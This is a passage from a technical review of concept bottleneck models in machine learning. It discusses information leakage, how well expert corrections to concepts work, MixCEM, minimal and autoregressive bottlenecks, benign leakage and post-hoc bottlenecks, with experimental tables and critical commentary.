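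Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores beat OIS on all datasets. Their figures support this for CTL, which was ahead in all eight settings and had a statistically significant correlation in each, but ICL was ahead in only five. On the skin lesions, CTL's correlation was 0.49, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in R − B. The results cover only joint models. A low weight on the concept loss raises both leakage and the damage from correction, so part of the correlation probably comes from varying that weight. The TabularToy pair avoids this problem because its two models had the same weight.

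The measure R − B is zero in the original coin example, even though correction lowers accuracy by 25 points, because the true concept alone cannot give more than 75% accuracy. This hardly matters in the eight settings, where the true concepts almost completely determine the answer. R − B also describes only full correction, so it misses the drop in accuracy from partial correction and cannot test whether related concepts were left unchanged.

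Koh and colleagues were puzzled that their knee models gained less from correction when the label predictor was linear than when it had three layers. Another experiment by Parisini and colleagues may explain why. They changed the answer rules in three synthetic datasets so that a linear predictor could not follow them, and one trained on the true concepts reached only 69% to 86% accuracy. Joint models with a linear predictor then leaked more in seven of nine comparisons. The encoder had apparently learned to put the combinations that the predictor could not compute into the concept scores. That would let a linear knee model match the three-layer one before correction and fall behind it afterwards.

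### Models that represent a concept by a vector

In an ordinary bottleneck, a correction deletes the leaked information because a concept has only one number. Concept embedding models, which Parisini and colleagues describe as widely regarded as state of the art, give each concept more room. From each image, the encoder computes two vectors per concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", often with 16 numbers each. It also computes a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

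v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

for every concept. To correct a concept, the user sets p to 1 or 0, so that f receives v⁺ or v⁻ alone.

Both vectors come from the image, and the training loss compares only p with the concept label, so the vectors can hold almost anything that helps predict the answer. In the coin example, one of the numbers in v⁺ could store u. Setting p to 1 would pass that number on unchanged, and the model would stay at 100%. This is why concept embedding models work well with incomplete concept sets. With 22 bird attributes, a concept embedding model named 74.4% of species correctly, compared with 56.5% for an ordinary joint bottleneck and 71.4% for a deep network trained without concept labels.

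Parisini and colleagues found that the accuracy of these models rose with how much information about the answer their vectors contained, while concept accuracy made no consistent difference. A stronger concept loss reduced leakage between concepts in ordinary bottlenecks, but in these models it increased leakage, and each vector contained more information about the other concepts.

Corrections usually raise the accuracy of concept embedding models, but Parisini and colleagues doubt that this shows the models rely on the concepts. During training, random corrections set p to its true value for some concepts (each with a probability of 25% in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments), which always selects the vector for the concept's true state. The model can therefore lower its loss by storing more information about the answer in that vector than in the other one, which Parisini and colleagues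 call alignment leakage. Correcting a concept at test time also selects the more informative vector, so accuracy rises for a reason that has little to do with the concept's meaning.

They detected alignment leakage on the birds and on TabularToy but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesions. It was stronger in models that had received more random corrections. They only hypothesize that something similar may help explain the good response to correction. But they did find models with severe leakage that lost nothing under full correction, so R − B is a weak indicator of leakage in this design.

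Falling accuracy after correction does not prove that an ordinary bottleneck has leakage, though Parisini and colleagues treat it as proof. Accuracy also fell under partial correction in the example without leakage above, and false labels for hidden bird parts lowered it in Shin and colleagues' tests. Parisini and colleagues also treat rising accuracy as inconclusive, and that claim is well supported.

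### Leakage poisoning

Corrections leave the vectors in place, including whatever is wrong with them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied this by adding noise to test images, setting up to 10% of the pixel values to their minimum or maximum. A person may still be able to read such an image and might correct the model's concepts. They compared ordinary bottlenecks with models that have a bypass, a path for information outside the named concepts. The bypass models included concept embedding models and a hybrid model that adds 50 unlabeled units to the concept layer. The table shows accuracy before and after the oracle corrected all concepts, with 22 attributes for the birds and nine for the animals.

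| Model | Birds, clean | Birds, noisy | Animals, clean | Animals, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint bottleneck | 56.5% → 79.6% | 5.4% → 79.6% | 76.3% → 69.6% | 15.4% → 69.6% |
| Hybrid model | 72.1% → 87.5% | 4.8% → 24.3% | 89.4% → 92.4% | 18.1% → 28.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% → 92.1% | 6.8% → 44.6% | 90.1% → 96.7% | 17.4% → 35.5% |
| Classifier that sees only the true concepts | 87.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% |

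The noise ruined every model's uncorrected answers. Correcting every concept gave the ordinary bottleneck exactly the same accuracy on noisy and clean images, because it replaced every score with a constant and left nothing from the image. In the other two models, the extra units or the vectors still came from the noisy image, so f combined the corrected concepts with values unlike any in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. When they plotted the inputs to f in two dimensions, the noisy and clean images formed separate groups even after they had corrected every concept.

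On the noisy animal images, the fully corrected concept embedding model was right 35.5% of the time, while a classifier given only the nine true attributes reached 76.4%. The researchers propose as a minimum standard that, for any set of corrected concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only those concepts. The ordinary bottleneck model also falls short of this standard after full correction, on both clean and noisy images, but by less than 10 points.

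On clean animal images, the fully corrected concept embedding model was 27 points more accurate than the ordinary bottleneck, and correction raised its accuracy while lowering the bottleneck's. On noisy images, the concept embedding model was 34 points less accurate. A developer who compared only their intervention curves on clean images would have picked the model that is much harder to correct when the images change.

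A longer concept list does not reliably prevent poisoning. On noisy images, the concept embedding model recovered to 96.1% accuracy with all 112 bird attributes, but to only 44.8% with all 85 animal attributes. On clean animal images it reached 98.9%, and the ordinary bottleneck reached 99.5% on both clean and noisy ones. Both datasets label concepts by species, which makes the recovered accuracies optimistic for every model. The gap between models remains, since they all received the same concept values.

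### How MixCEM decides when to use leaked information

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model that keeps the bypass for familiar images and closes it for unfamiliar ones. They call it the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, or MixCEM. For each concept, it learns two global vectors, g⁺ for "present" and g⁻ for "absent", which are the same for every image. It also computes two residual vectors, r⁺ and r⁻, from the image. These residuals can hold the leaked information. The vector for "present" is

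v⁺ = g⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺,

and v⁻ has the same form. H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction, which is 0 bits when the encoder is certain and 1 bit when p is 0.5. With p = 0.99 the model keeps 92% of the residual, with p = 0.9 it keeps 53%, and with p = 0.6 only 3%. The rule relies on an observation from the noise experiments, in which the concept predictions for noisy images were much less certain than those for clean ones.

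A correction then selects v⁺ or v⁻, as in a concept embedding model. For an unfamiliar image, that vector is close to a global one, so f receives an input similar to those it was trained on. An extra loss term trains f to give the right answer from the global vectors alone, with the true concepts selecting between them. Training also drops residuals at random, so that f learns to work without them. Finally, the researchers rescale the concept probabilities on validation data to make the model's confidence match how often it is right.

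The next table shows accuracy on the noisy animal images as the oracle corrected a growing share of the concept groups, chosen at random. IntCEM is a concept embedding model whose training loss also rewards good answers after simulated corrections.

| Model | 0% corrected | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint bottleneck | 15.4% | 27.2% | 35.3% | 46.3% | 58.1% | 69.6% |
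| Concept embedding model | 17.4% | 22.1% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 31.6% | 35.5% |
| IntCEM | 20.0% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% | 42.1% |
| MixCEM | 16.7% | 33.7% | 45.4% | 59.0% | 72.4% | 83.7% |
| Classifier that sees only the corrected concepts | 1.2% | 14.2% | 30.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% | 76.4% |

Of the four models, only MixCEM never fell below the classifier in the last row. It ended 7 points above that classifier, so it still drew some useful information from the noisy images. After full correction, it reached 98.5% on clean images, about 15 points more than on noisy ones. On the noisy bird task with 22 attributes, it reached 90.4%, compared with 78.0% for IntCEM. Without corrections, MixCEM was less than two points behind the best concept-based model on each clean version of the bird and animal tasks.

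MixCEM's advantage also held when the images were changed in other ways, including blurring, rotation and lower resolution. When models were trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, MixCEM again did best after full correction, but only by about 3 points over the best alternative. It did worse than the concepts-only classifier on CIFAR10, a set of small everyday images whose concept labels came from CLIP. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the noisy labels.

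The gate is weak because it relies on the encoder being uncertain. If a shift makes the encoder confidently wrong, the residual stays in, and rescaling the probabilities on familiar validation images does not guarantee that this won't happen. The researchers also point to images so altered that an expert can no longer recognise a concept. Nobody can correct such a concept, and the corrupted residual may remain.

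They also trained MixCEM on the birds without a concept loss, so the encoder was not directly trained to match the concept labels. Its concept predictions got worse, as expected, but its accuracy still rose strongly when concepts were corrected, on both clean and noisy images. The loss term for the global vectors had already trained f to use true concepts, which the oracle supplied during correction. A model that predicts its concepts poorly can therefore still have a steep intervention curve.

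## Removing leakage or controlling it

MixCEM keeps the leaked information but restricts when the label predictor can use it. Most earlier work tried to keep this information from affecting the answer at all. If the listed concepts determine the answer, a model can ignore the rest of the image without losing accuracy. Otherwise, a model without leakage can be no more accurate than the best predictor from the true concepts, which is right 75% of the time in the coin example.

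### Hard concepts, predicted in sequence

Havasi and colleagues give the label predictor f only 0s and 1s and train it on the true concepts. Their model treats the encoder's scores as probabilities rather than rounding them. It draws many possible sets of 0-or-1 concepts, runs f on each set and averages the predictions.

In the coin example, f learns from the true concepts that the answer is 1 in half the cases where c is present. A score of 0.6 gives an average prediction of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.45. Both are below 0.5, so the model always answers 0 and is right on 75% of images. When an expert enters 1 for a present concept, the average becomes 0.5 and accuracy stays at 75%, because the leak never improved the model's accuracy.

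Havasi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of hard models to gaps in the concept list and to the ordinary encoder, which scores each concept separately and so cannot express how concepts depend on each other. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a score of 0.5. Then 25% of the sampled concept sets have both and 25% have neither, so half of the sets passed to f are impossible.

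Their autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the values already drawn for each new prediction:

log p(c | x) = Σₖ log p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

A model that predicts concepts one after another can give "scales" a probability of zero once it has drawn "fur". This dependence also lets an expert's correction to one concept change the others, although a correction to a late concept has to change the probabilities of earlier ones. According to Makonnen and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues handle this with importance-weighted sampling. Such a method generally draws the other concepts as usual and weights each draw by the probability the model gave to the expert's value. If the expert enters "scales", every draw with fur gets a weight of zero, and the probability of fur drops from 0.5 to 0 without the expert being asked about it. The drawback is speed, because the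 model can't predict all the concepts at once.

The accuracy of this design depends on how complete the concept list is. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained several designs on the birds with the complete list. The autoregressive model named 76.1% of species correctly, compared with 70.8% for a joint model with soft scores and 64.4% for an independently trained hard model that was not autoregressive. The order reversed when Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega withheld part of the list in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. On MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, their autoregressive model identified the object's shape 24.2% of the time, while an ordinary joint bottleneck did so 99.9% of the time. The remaining concepts gave little information about the shape, so the ordinary model must have got the answer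 through leakage.

For missing information, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a few extra 0-or-1 units that learn from the data without labels. A user who needs an answer based on the named concepts alone can switch the channel off. A small network then guesses the likely values of the extra units from the concepts, and f uses those guesses. Comparing the two modes also shows how complete the concept list is, through the ratio

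I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

which is 1 if the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the answer. In the coin example it is 0.31 / 0.81 = 0.38.

Havasi and colleagues write that the side channel raised accuracy without making corrections less effective. Sun and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that the side channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to intervene. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Ragkousis and Parbhoo also object that the leftover information is hard to interpret and to separate from the concepts. The noise experiments suggest that the benefit of correction depends on image quality, since the hybrid model gained from correction on clean images but recovered little on noisy ones.

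### Passing a correction on to related concepts

Stochastic concept bottleneck models, designed by Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, avoid the slow sequence by drawing all the concepts at once. As Makonnen and colleagues describe them, these models still use hard concepts, but they learn one joint distribution over all the concept logits and then turn the logits into probabilities. Correcting one logit shifts the others by the covariance formula given earlier. For fur and scales the covariance would be strongly negative, so raising one logit would lower the other.

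Almudévar and colleagues found that autoregressive and stochastic models avoided much of the rise in error that ordinary bottlenecks sometimes show when an oracle corrects many concepts. However, when the concept list was incomplete, the stochastic models were less accurate than the ordinary model before correction. On CIFAR-10, they reached 62.3%, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary model.

Concept realignment, which Singhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, also aims to carry a correction over to the other concepts. This can reduce the number of questions the expert has to answer, but it cannot supply information that the concept list lacks. The bird results may also overstate the benefit, because when all birds of a species share the same labels, one attribute predicts the others more reliably than it would if each bird were labeled individually.

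### Penalties on the extra information

A concept loss trains each score to predict its concept but does not directly penalize other information in the score. Almudévar and colleagues add such a penalty in what they call minimal concept bottleneck models. They try to minimize I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the score for concept j contains about the image beyond the concept itself, by training each score to be predictable from the true concept label alone.

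For a yes-or-no concept, the predicted score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. When the concept is present, the penalty for a score s is γ(s − 3)²/2, where γ sets the penalty's strength. Training also adds random noise with a variance of 1 to every score. In the coin example, suppose an encoder represents u by scoring c at 2.9 or 3.1. This adds very little penalty, but the noise hides the difference. Scores of 2 and 4 would be easier to tell apart, but each would incur a penalty of γ/2, and f would still confuse them 16% of the time. To correct a concept, the user enters 3 or −3 and doesn't have to guess a percentile.

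Almudévar and colleagues trained these models on incomplete concept lists and measured how much the scores revealed about the withheld factors. The table gives task accuracy before correction, with the leakage measure in brackets. This measure is the share of uncertainty about the withheld factors that the scores remove beyond what the true concepts remove. Shapes3D is the set of computer-generated images that Parisini and colleagues also used.

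| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint bottleneck | 100.0% (18.1%) | 73.8% (18.5%) | 77.6% (3.8%) | 91.1% (1.4%) |
| Autoregressive | 29.7% (18.4%) | 68.9% (18.2%) | 75.5% (3.9%) | 89.9% (1.6%) |
| Stochastic | 29.7% (21.8%) | 62.3% (18.3%) | 73.5% (3.6%) | 91.8% (1.2%) |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 100.0% (2.5%) | 72.4% (18.0%) | 78.3% (3.4%) | 90.6% (1.0%) |
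| Minimal, medium penalty | 32.2% (0.2%) | 70.8% (18.1%) | 77.4% (2.8%) | 90.1% (0.9%) |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 30.1% (0.0%) | 70.5% (17.6%) | 73.5% (2.4%) | 88.7% (0.7%) |

The autoregressive and stochastic models show as much leakage as the ordinary one because the measurement uses the encoder's scores before the model turns them into 0s and 1s. Their low accuracy on Shapes3D shows that the extra information did not reach the answer.

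The weakly penalised model has the opposite problem. It is always right on Shapes3D, although, judging by the hard models, the concepts alone support an accuracy of about 30%. Its scores must therefore reveal nearly the whole answer. Its measured leakage is only 2.5% because the measure covers the withheld factors, here the colours of the floor and the wall, and not the answer itself. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed little of the measured leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for highly varied images. On the birds, the strong penalty cut the leakage by about a third and lowered accuracy by 4 points. Concept accuracy hardly changed, at 95.8% compared with 96.3%.

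When an oracle corrected only some of the concepts, the minimal models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most, clearly more than the autoregressive and stochastic ones. A stronger penalty increased the gain only once the oracle had corrected many concepts. All designs responded about equally on the animals, where little had leaked. On Shapes3D and MPI3D, corrections changed little for any model because the concepts were poor predictors of the answer.

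In practice, nobody has labels for the withheld factors, so a developer needs another way to choose γ. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the oracle impurity score, whose rank correlation with their leakage measure was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets. Parisini and colleagues had found that score unstable when they recomputed it for the same model, so it may be only a rough guide.

Galliamov and colleagues use a broader penalty. Their objective is to maximise

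I(Z; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β I(X; Ĉ),

where Z is the encoder's internal representation, Ĉ the concept scores, and β = 0.5 in their experiments. The first term rewards scores that preserve what Z contains. The last term penalises everything that the scores reveal about the image, including the concepts themselves. The middle term rewards everything they reveal about the answer, whether or not it comes from the concepts. In the coin example, giving c a score of 0.6 or 0.9 depending on u adds 0.5 bit to each of the three quantities. The objective rises by 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so as written it favours the leak.

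The penalty nevertheless raised accuracy on the birds, from 70.8% to 72.7% for the soft joint model, from 64.4% to about 69% for the independent hard model, and from 76.1% to 77.7% for the autoregressive model. Changes on the animals were small and sometimes negative. On aPY, a more varied set of photographs, the soft joint model rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, about level with a dense network at 86.6%. Corrections also worked better with the penalty. As the oracle corrected more groups of bird attributes, the soft joint model's accuracy averaged 65.6% with the penalty and 54.4% without it. Accuracy rose steadily with the penalty but dipped partway through without it.

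The explanation for these gains is less convincing. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in each model during training and found that ordinary bottlenecks sometimes compressed the image more than the penalised ones did. They conclude that ordinary models compress indiscriminately and lose useful features. They also tried six values of β and found the results inconclusive. The penalty needs a probabilistic approximation, so their penalised models differ slightly in design from the originals, and some of the gain may come from that change.

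### The case for leakage that stays in its place

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal when the concept list is incomplete. Using language models to write longer lists has not solved the problem, because models built on those lists still tend to perform worse than dense networks in the papers that introduce them. A useful model therefore needs another source of information about the answer, added without making concept corrections less effective.

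The proposal divides the representation of each concept i into two parts. The concept part, C̄ᵢ, is what an expert overwrites. The residual part, Rᵢ, stays as it was. Leakage counts as benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the residuals R to contain everything that the image reveals about the answer and the concepts do not:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The second, localisation, requires each concept's part to contribute as much information about the answer as the true concept would:

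I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". If the model stored a copy of concept i in the residual, the left-hand side would drop, because C̄ᵢ would add nothing new.

If there are four possible answers, one for each combination of the coins c and u, a model that keeps c in the concept part and u in the residual meets both conditions. Each side of the first equation is 1 bit, the uncertainty about u, and each side of the second is 1 bit, the uncertainty about c. But in the original coin example, where the answer is 1 only if both coins are 1, the same ideal model fails the second condition. Its concept part contributes 0.5 bit once u is known, while the true concept alone contributes 0.31 bit. The definition works better when each concept contributes separately to the answer than when the answer depends on combinations of concepts.

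Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding one term to the training loss, the task loss after an oracle has corrected every concept:

L_int = average of T(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the representation of x after the correction. In an ordinary bottleneck with one score per concept, this representation contains only the true concepts, so L_int is the loss used in independent training. In a model with residuals, f has to learn to combine the true concepts with the information in the residuals.

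If T is the cross-entropy loss and f is flexible enough, the lowest loss f can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about Y that remains given the concepts and the residual. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction does not change the residual. When Espinosa Zarlenga added L_int to an ordinary joint bottleneck on the animals with nine attributes, the joint model began with higher accuracy than an independent model but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote its scores.

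There is no comparable proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that it is simpler to read a concept from where the correction puts it than to encode it again elsewhere. One supporting experiment trained a dense network with L_int but no concept loss, treating 22 of its internal units as concepts. After this training, correcting those units raised the network's accuracy. The units also came to track their concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8%.

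The main test used the birds with 22 attributes. Before any correction, a hybrid model with 500 unlabeled units and L_int identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent model without such units. The two predicted concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the fully corrected independent model. Without L_int, hybrid models of this size had hardly responded to corrections. Adding L_int lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by only about 10%.

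Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species to test whether the hybrid used concepts as the independent model did. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared 2.0 with the independent model. The overlap shows that the hybrid gives its named concepts sensible weights. But it is weak evidence of how much of the answer comes from the other 500 units, because many small weights can add up without any reaching the top five. The gap of almost 26 points in accuracy suggests that these units contribute a great deal.

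This defence does not cover changed images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections fail in unfamiliar conditions and treats the learning of shortcuts as a general weakness of neural networks. L_int resembles the loss term that trains MixCEM to predict from its global vectors, but L_int has no gate that closes the residual path when the encoder is uncertain.

Almudévar and colleagues are close to this position. As future work, they suggest adding a separate unit for useful information outside the concept list, so that the concept scores can stay pure. Both sides would then keep leaked information out of the part that an expert overwrites, but they disagree about whether a model needs the extra information.

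### A correction that scrambles the residual

Espinosa Zarlenga's paper already conceded that the two conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections, because the label predictor also has to use the representation properly. In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, published a reply titled *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They proved that correcting a concept can raise the expected loss by any amount even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

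Their construction uses two fair coins, a listed concept c and an unlisted factor u. The label is y = c + b·u, where b is a constant larger than 1. The encoder gets c wrong with a small probability p. The residual z stores whether u differs from the encoder's prediction ĉ (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), rather than u itself. The label predictor can therefore recover u perfectly from ĉ and z together, even when ĉ is wrong.

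Suppose b = 10 and an image has c = 1 and u = 1, so the right answer is 11. If the encoder wrongly predicts ĉ = 0, then z is 1 because u differs from ĉ.

| | Concept value | Residual z | u as f recovers it | Output | Distance from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 10 |

The expert has entered the true value, but z described u relative to the old, wrong prediction, so f decodes u incorrectly once that prediction changes. With p = 1%, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. In general it rises from p to b²p, which grows without limit as b increases. Localisation holds exactly, because ĉ gives 1 bit about the answer once z is known, the same amount that c gives on its own. Sufficiency falls short by the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is 0.08 bit for p = 1% and approaches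 zero as p does.

The harm can be "arbitrarily large" only because it grows with the scale of the answer. The variance of y is (1 + b²)/4, and the added error is always less than 4p times that variance, so relative to the variance it becomes negligible as the encoder improves. The model's accuracy also does not change, because it gives a wrong answer for a share p of images both before and after the correction. The theorem mainly shows that measuring information in bits is not enough to predict how f will combine a corrected concept with an old residual. Training with L_int would penalise this predictor, because the example has one concept and L_int measures the loss after that concept is corrected.

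### Harm along the way

When a model has many concepts, L_int covers only the state in which the expert has corrected all of them. A user of a model with 50 concepts will probably check only a few. Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as the average task loss after the correction minus the average loss before any correction. They call it endpoint harm if S contains every concept and partial harm otherwise. The earlier example with two encoder scores showed that a model can be right before any correction and after all concepts are corrected, but wrong when only some are.

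To prevent this, they add a penalty on every harmful step. Let ℓ_S be the task loss on one image after the concepts in S have their true values. The monotonic loss is

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S),

where the average runs over images, sets S and the next concept i to correct. It is zero when correcting one more concept never raises the loss. There are far too many sets to check, so training samples five random steps for each batch of images. The penalty changes only the residual and the label predictor. Otherwise the encoder could reduce it by making its concept predictions worse.

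Verghese and colleagues first trained 10,500 small hybrid models on artificial data with five listed concepts and between two and 15 unlisted ones. With only five listed concepts, they could test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int made full correction helpful on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding L_mono reduced the worst harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%, though L_mono alone improved full correction less than L_int did. When the answer depended more on unlisted concepts, the harm from full correction and the share of harmful orders rose, but the worst harm from partial correction did not.

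They then turned to the birds, using the original labels for each photograph. They chose 80 lists of 50 attributes, ranging from fairly informative to poor, and trained three hybrid models on each list. One had neither extra loss, one had L_int, and one had both. The models received images through a fixed CLIP network and had 32 residual units. They followed 512 random orders of correction for each model because 50 corrections have too many combinations to test them all.

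With L_int alone, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one harmful state. Adding L_mono cut this to 51.4%. Accuracy before correction stayed at about 78% in all three groups. Concept predictions were slightly worse with the extra losses, with an average squared error of 0.141 for the plain hybrid, 0.156 with L_int alone and 0.146 with both losses.

The increases in loss behind these percentages are small on average. A state counts as harmful if the average loss on the test set rises by more than 0.00000001. With L_int alone, the worst partial harm averaged 0.0054, which corresponds to a fall of about half a percent in the probability that the model typically gives to the right species, for example from 60% to 59.7%. With L_mono it averaged 0.0004. An order of 50 corrections also passes through 49 partly corrected states, any of which could show a tiny increase. However, an average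 over all test images can hide large damage to a few of them.

The benefit of correction was also small. In the models trained with L_int, correcting all 50 attributes lowered the average loss by only 0.0019, about a third of the worst rise along the way. The named concepts seem to have mattered little to these models' answers, perhaps because the photograph-level labels are noisy and the residual already contains most of what f needs. L_mono cannot fix this, because correcting concepts never raises the loss of a label predictor that ignores them, so the predictor incurs no penalty. L_int rewards good answers after full correction, but the label predictor can also get those from a rich residual.

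Verghese and colleagues mention other limits. Training and testing both take the concepts in random order, whereas a real system would probably follow a rule such as asking about the least certain concept first. Some of the sampled states are combinations of concepts that no bird could have, and the researchers suggest focusing future training on plausible ones.

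## Fitting a concept bottleneck to a trained dense network

Most of the models described so far learned their concepts from labels on the training images. Few datasets have such labels, and many useful networks have no concept layer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from a trained dense network, leave its weights unchanged, and fit a concept layer and a new label predictor to its internal representation. They call the result a post-hoc concept bottleneck.

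### From example images to concept vectors

Let h(x) be the representation of an image x, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. To add the concept "stripes", a developer collects 50 images with stripes and 50 without and runs them through the network. She then trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates the two groups of representations with a flat boundary and leaves the widest possible gap between them. The concept vector v for "stripes" is the vector perpendicular to this boundary that points towards the images with stripes. The example images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the network's training data with concepts.

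The score of concept i measures how far the representation extends in the direction of its vector:

sᵢ(x) = ⟨h(x), vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖².

The brackets ⟨ ⟩ stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds the results. ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the vector vᵢ. Suppose an image has the representation h = (2, 0.5). If the vector for "stripes" is (1, 0) and the vector for "grass" is (0.6, 0.8), the stripes score is 2 and the grass score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6.

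A linear label predictor then learns to predict the class from these scores. Its training loss includes a penalty, consisting almost entirely of the sum of the absolute weights, that sets many weights to exactly zero. Each class therefore depends on fewer concepts, few enough for a person to read through. In a skin lesion classifier, the largest weights for "malignant" belonged to blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also treat as warning signs.

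Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built concept vectors without any example images. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, represents both in the same space, so its vector for the word "stripes" can serve as a concept vector for images. They took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, by looking up what each class has, is, is made of or is part of. For "cat" this gives concepts such as "whiskers" and "sharp claws". The method needs a network like CLIP, and they warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils.

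### The residual and the accuracy it restores

A concept list may lack something the task needs, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual, a second linear predictor r that receives the whole representation h(x). They fit the concept part first, freeze it, and then train r to improve the sum of the two. The class scores become f(s(x)) + r(h(x)), where f is the label predictor on the concept scores s(x). They call this hybrid version PCBM-h.

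The table compares both versions with the original network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small everyday images in 10 and 100 classes. COCO-Stuff contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the task is to detect 20 kinds of object that often appear beside particular other things. HAM10000, which Parisini and colleagues also used, and ISIC contain images of skin lesions. The figures are accuracy for CIFAR and the birds, and AUC for the skin lesions. For COCO-Stuff they are mean average precision, which, like AUC, measures how well scores rank images.

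| Dataset | Original | Bottleneck, example images | Same with residual | Bottleneck, CLIP text | Same with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 0.755 | 0.769 |
| Birds | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | – | – |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | – | – |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | – | – |

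The plain bottleneck lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ISIC, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous when they write that it performs comparably to the original everywhere except on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the original is itself a linear classifier on a fixed network's representation, not a network trained for the task.

The HAM10000 bottleneck may have needed only eight concepts because the network had already learned to separate benign from malignant lesions. Much of the network's representation probably varies along that one distinction, so a few vectors related to it may be enough. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and 170 general concepts such as "dog", "snow" and "blurriness" cannot separate them all.

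On the bird dataset, the plain post-hoc bottleneck used 100 example images for each of 112 concepts, or 11,200 concept labels. A joint concept bottleneck model on the same fixed network reached 62.9% accuracy, slightly better than the original network, but it used all 112 labels for every training image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained the joint model with fewer labels and found that it needed about 20 times as many as the post-hoc bottleneck to reach a similar accuracy.

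The concept scores are linear functions of the representation h, so the plain bottleneck is a linear classifier on h in which each class's weight vector must be a weighted sum of concept vectors. Adding the residual r restores accuracy because r can supply any missing part of the weight vector. With enough training and no penalty on r, the hybrid could match the original classifier whatever the concepts were, even if their names were nonsense. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence about the quality of the concept list.

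On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the plain bottleneck and the hybrid, which adds a residual, usually agreed when the plain bottleneck was confident, and that the residual changed answers to fix mistakes. They add that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Both versions have the same concept weights because the residual is fitted after them, but in the hybrid these weights describe only part of the calculation.

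Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiments independently. They confirmed that post-hoc bottlenecks preserve performance and work without labelled concept datasets, but they did not confirm the third main claim, about global editing.

### Whether the scores match their names

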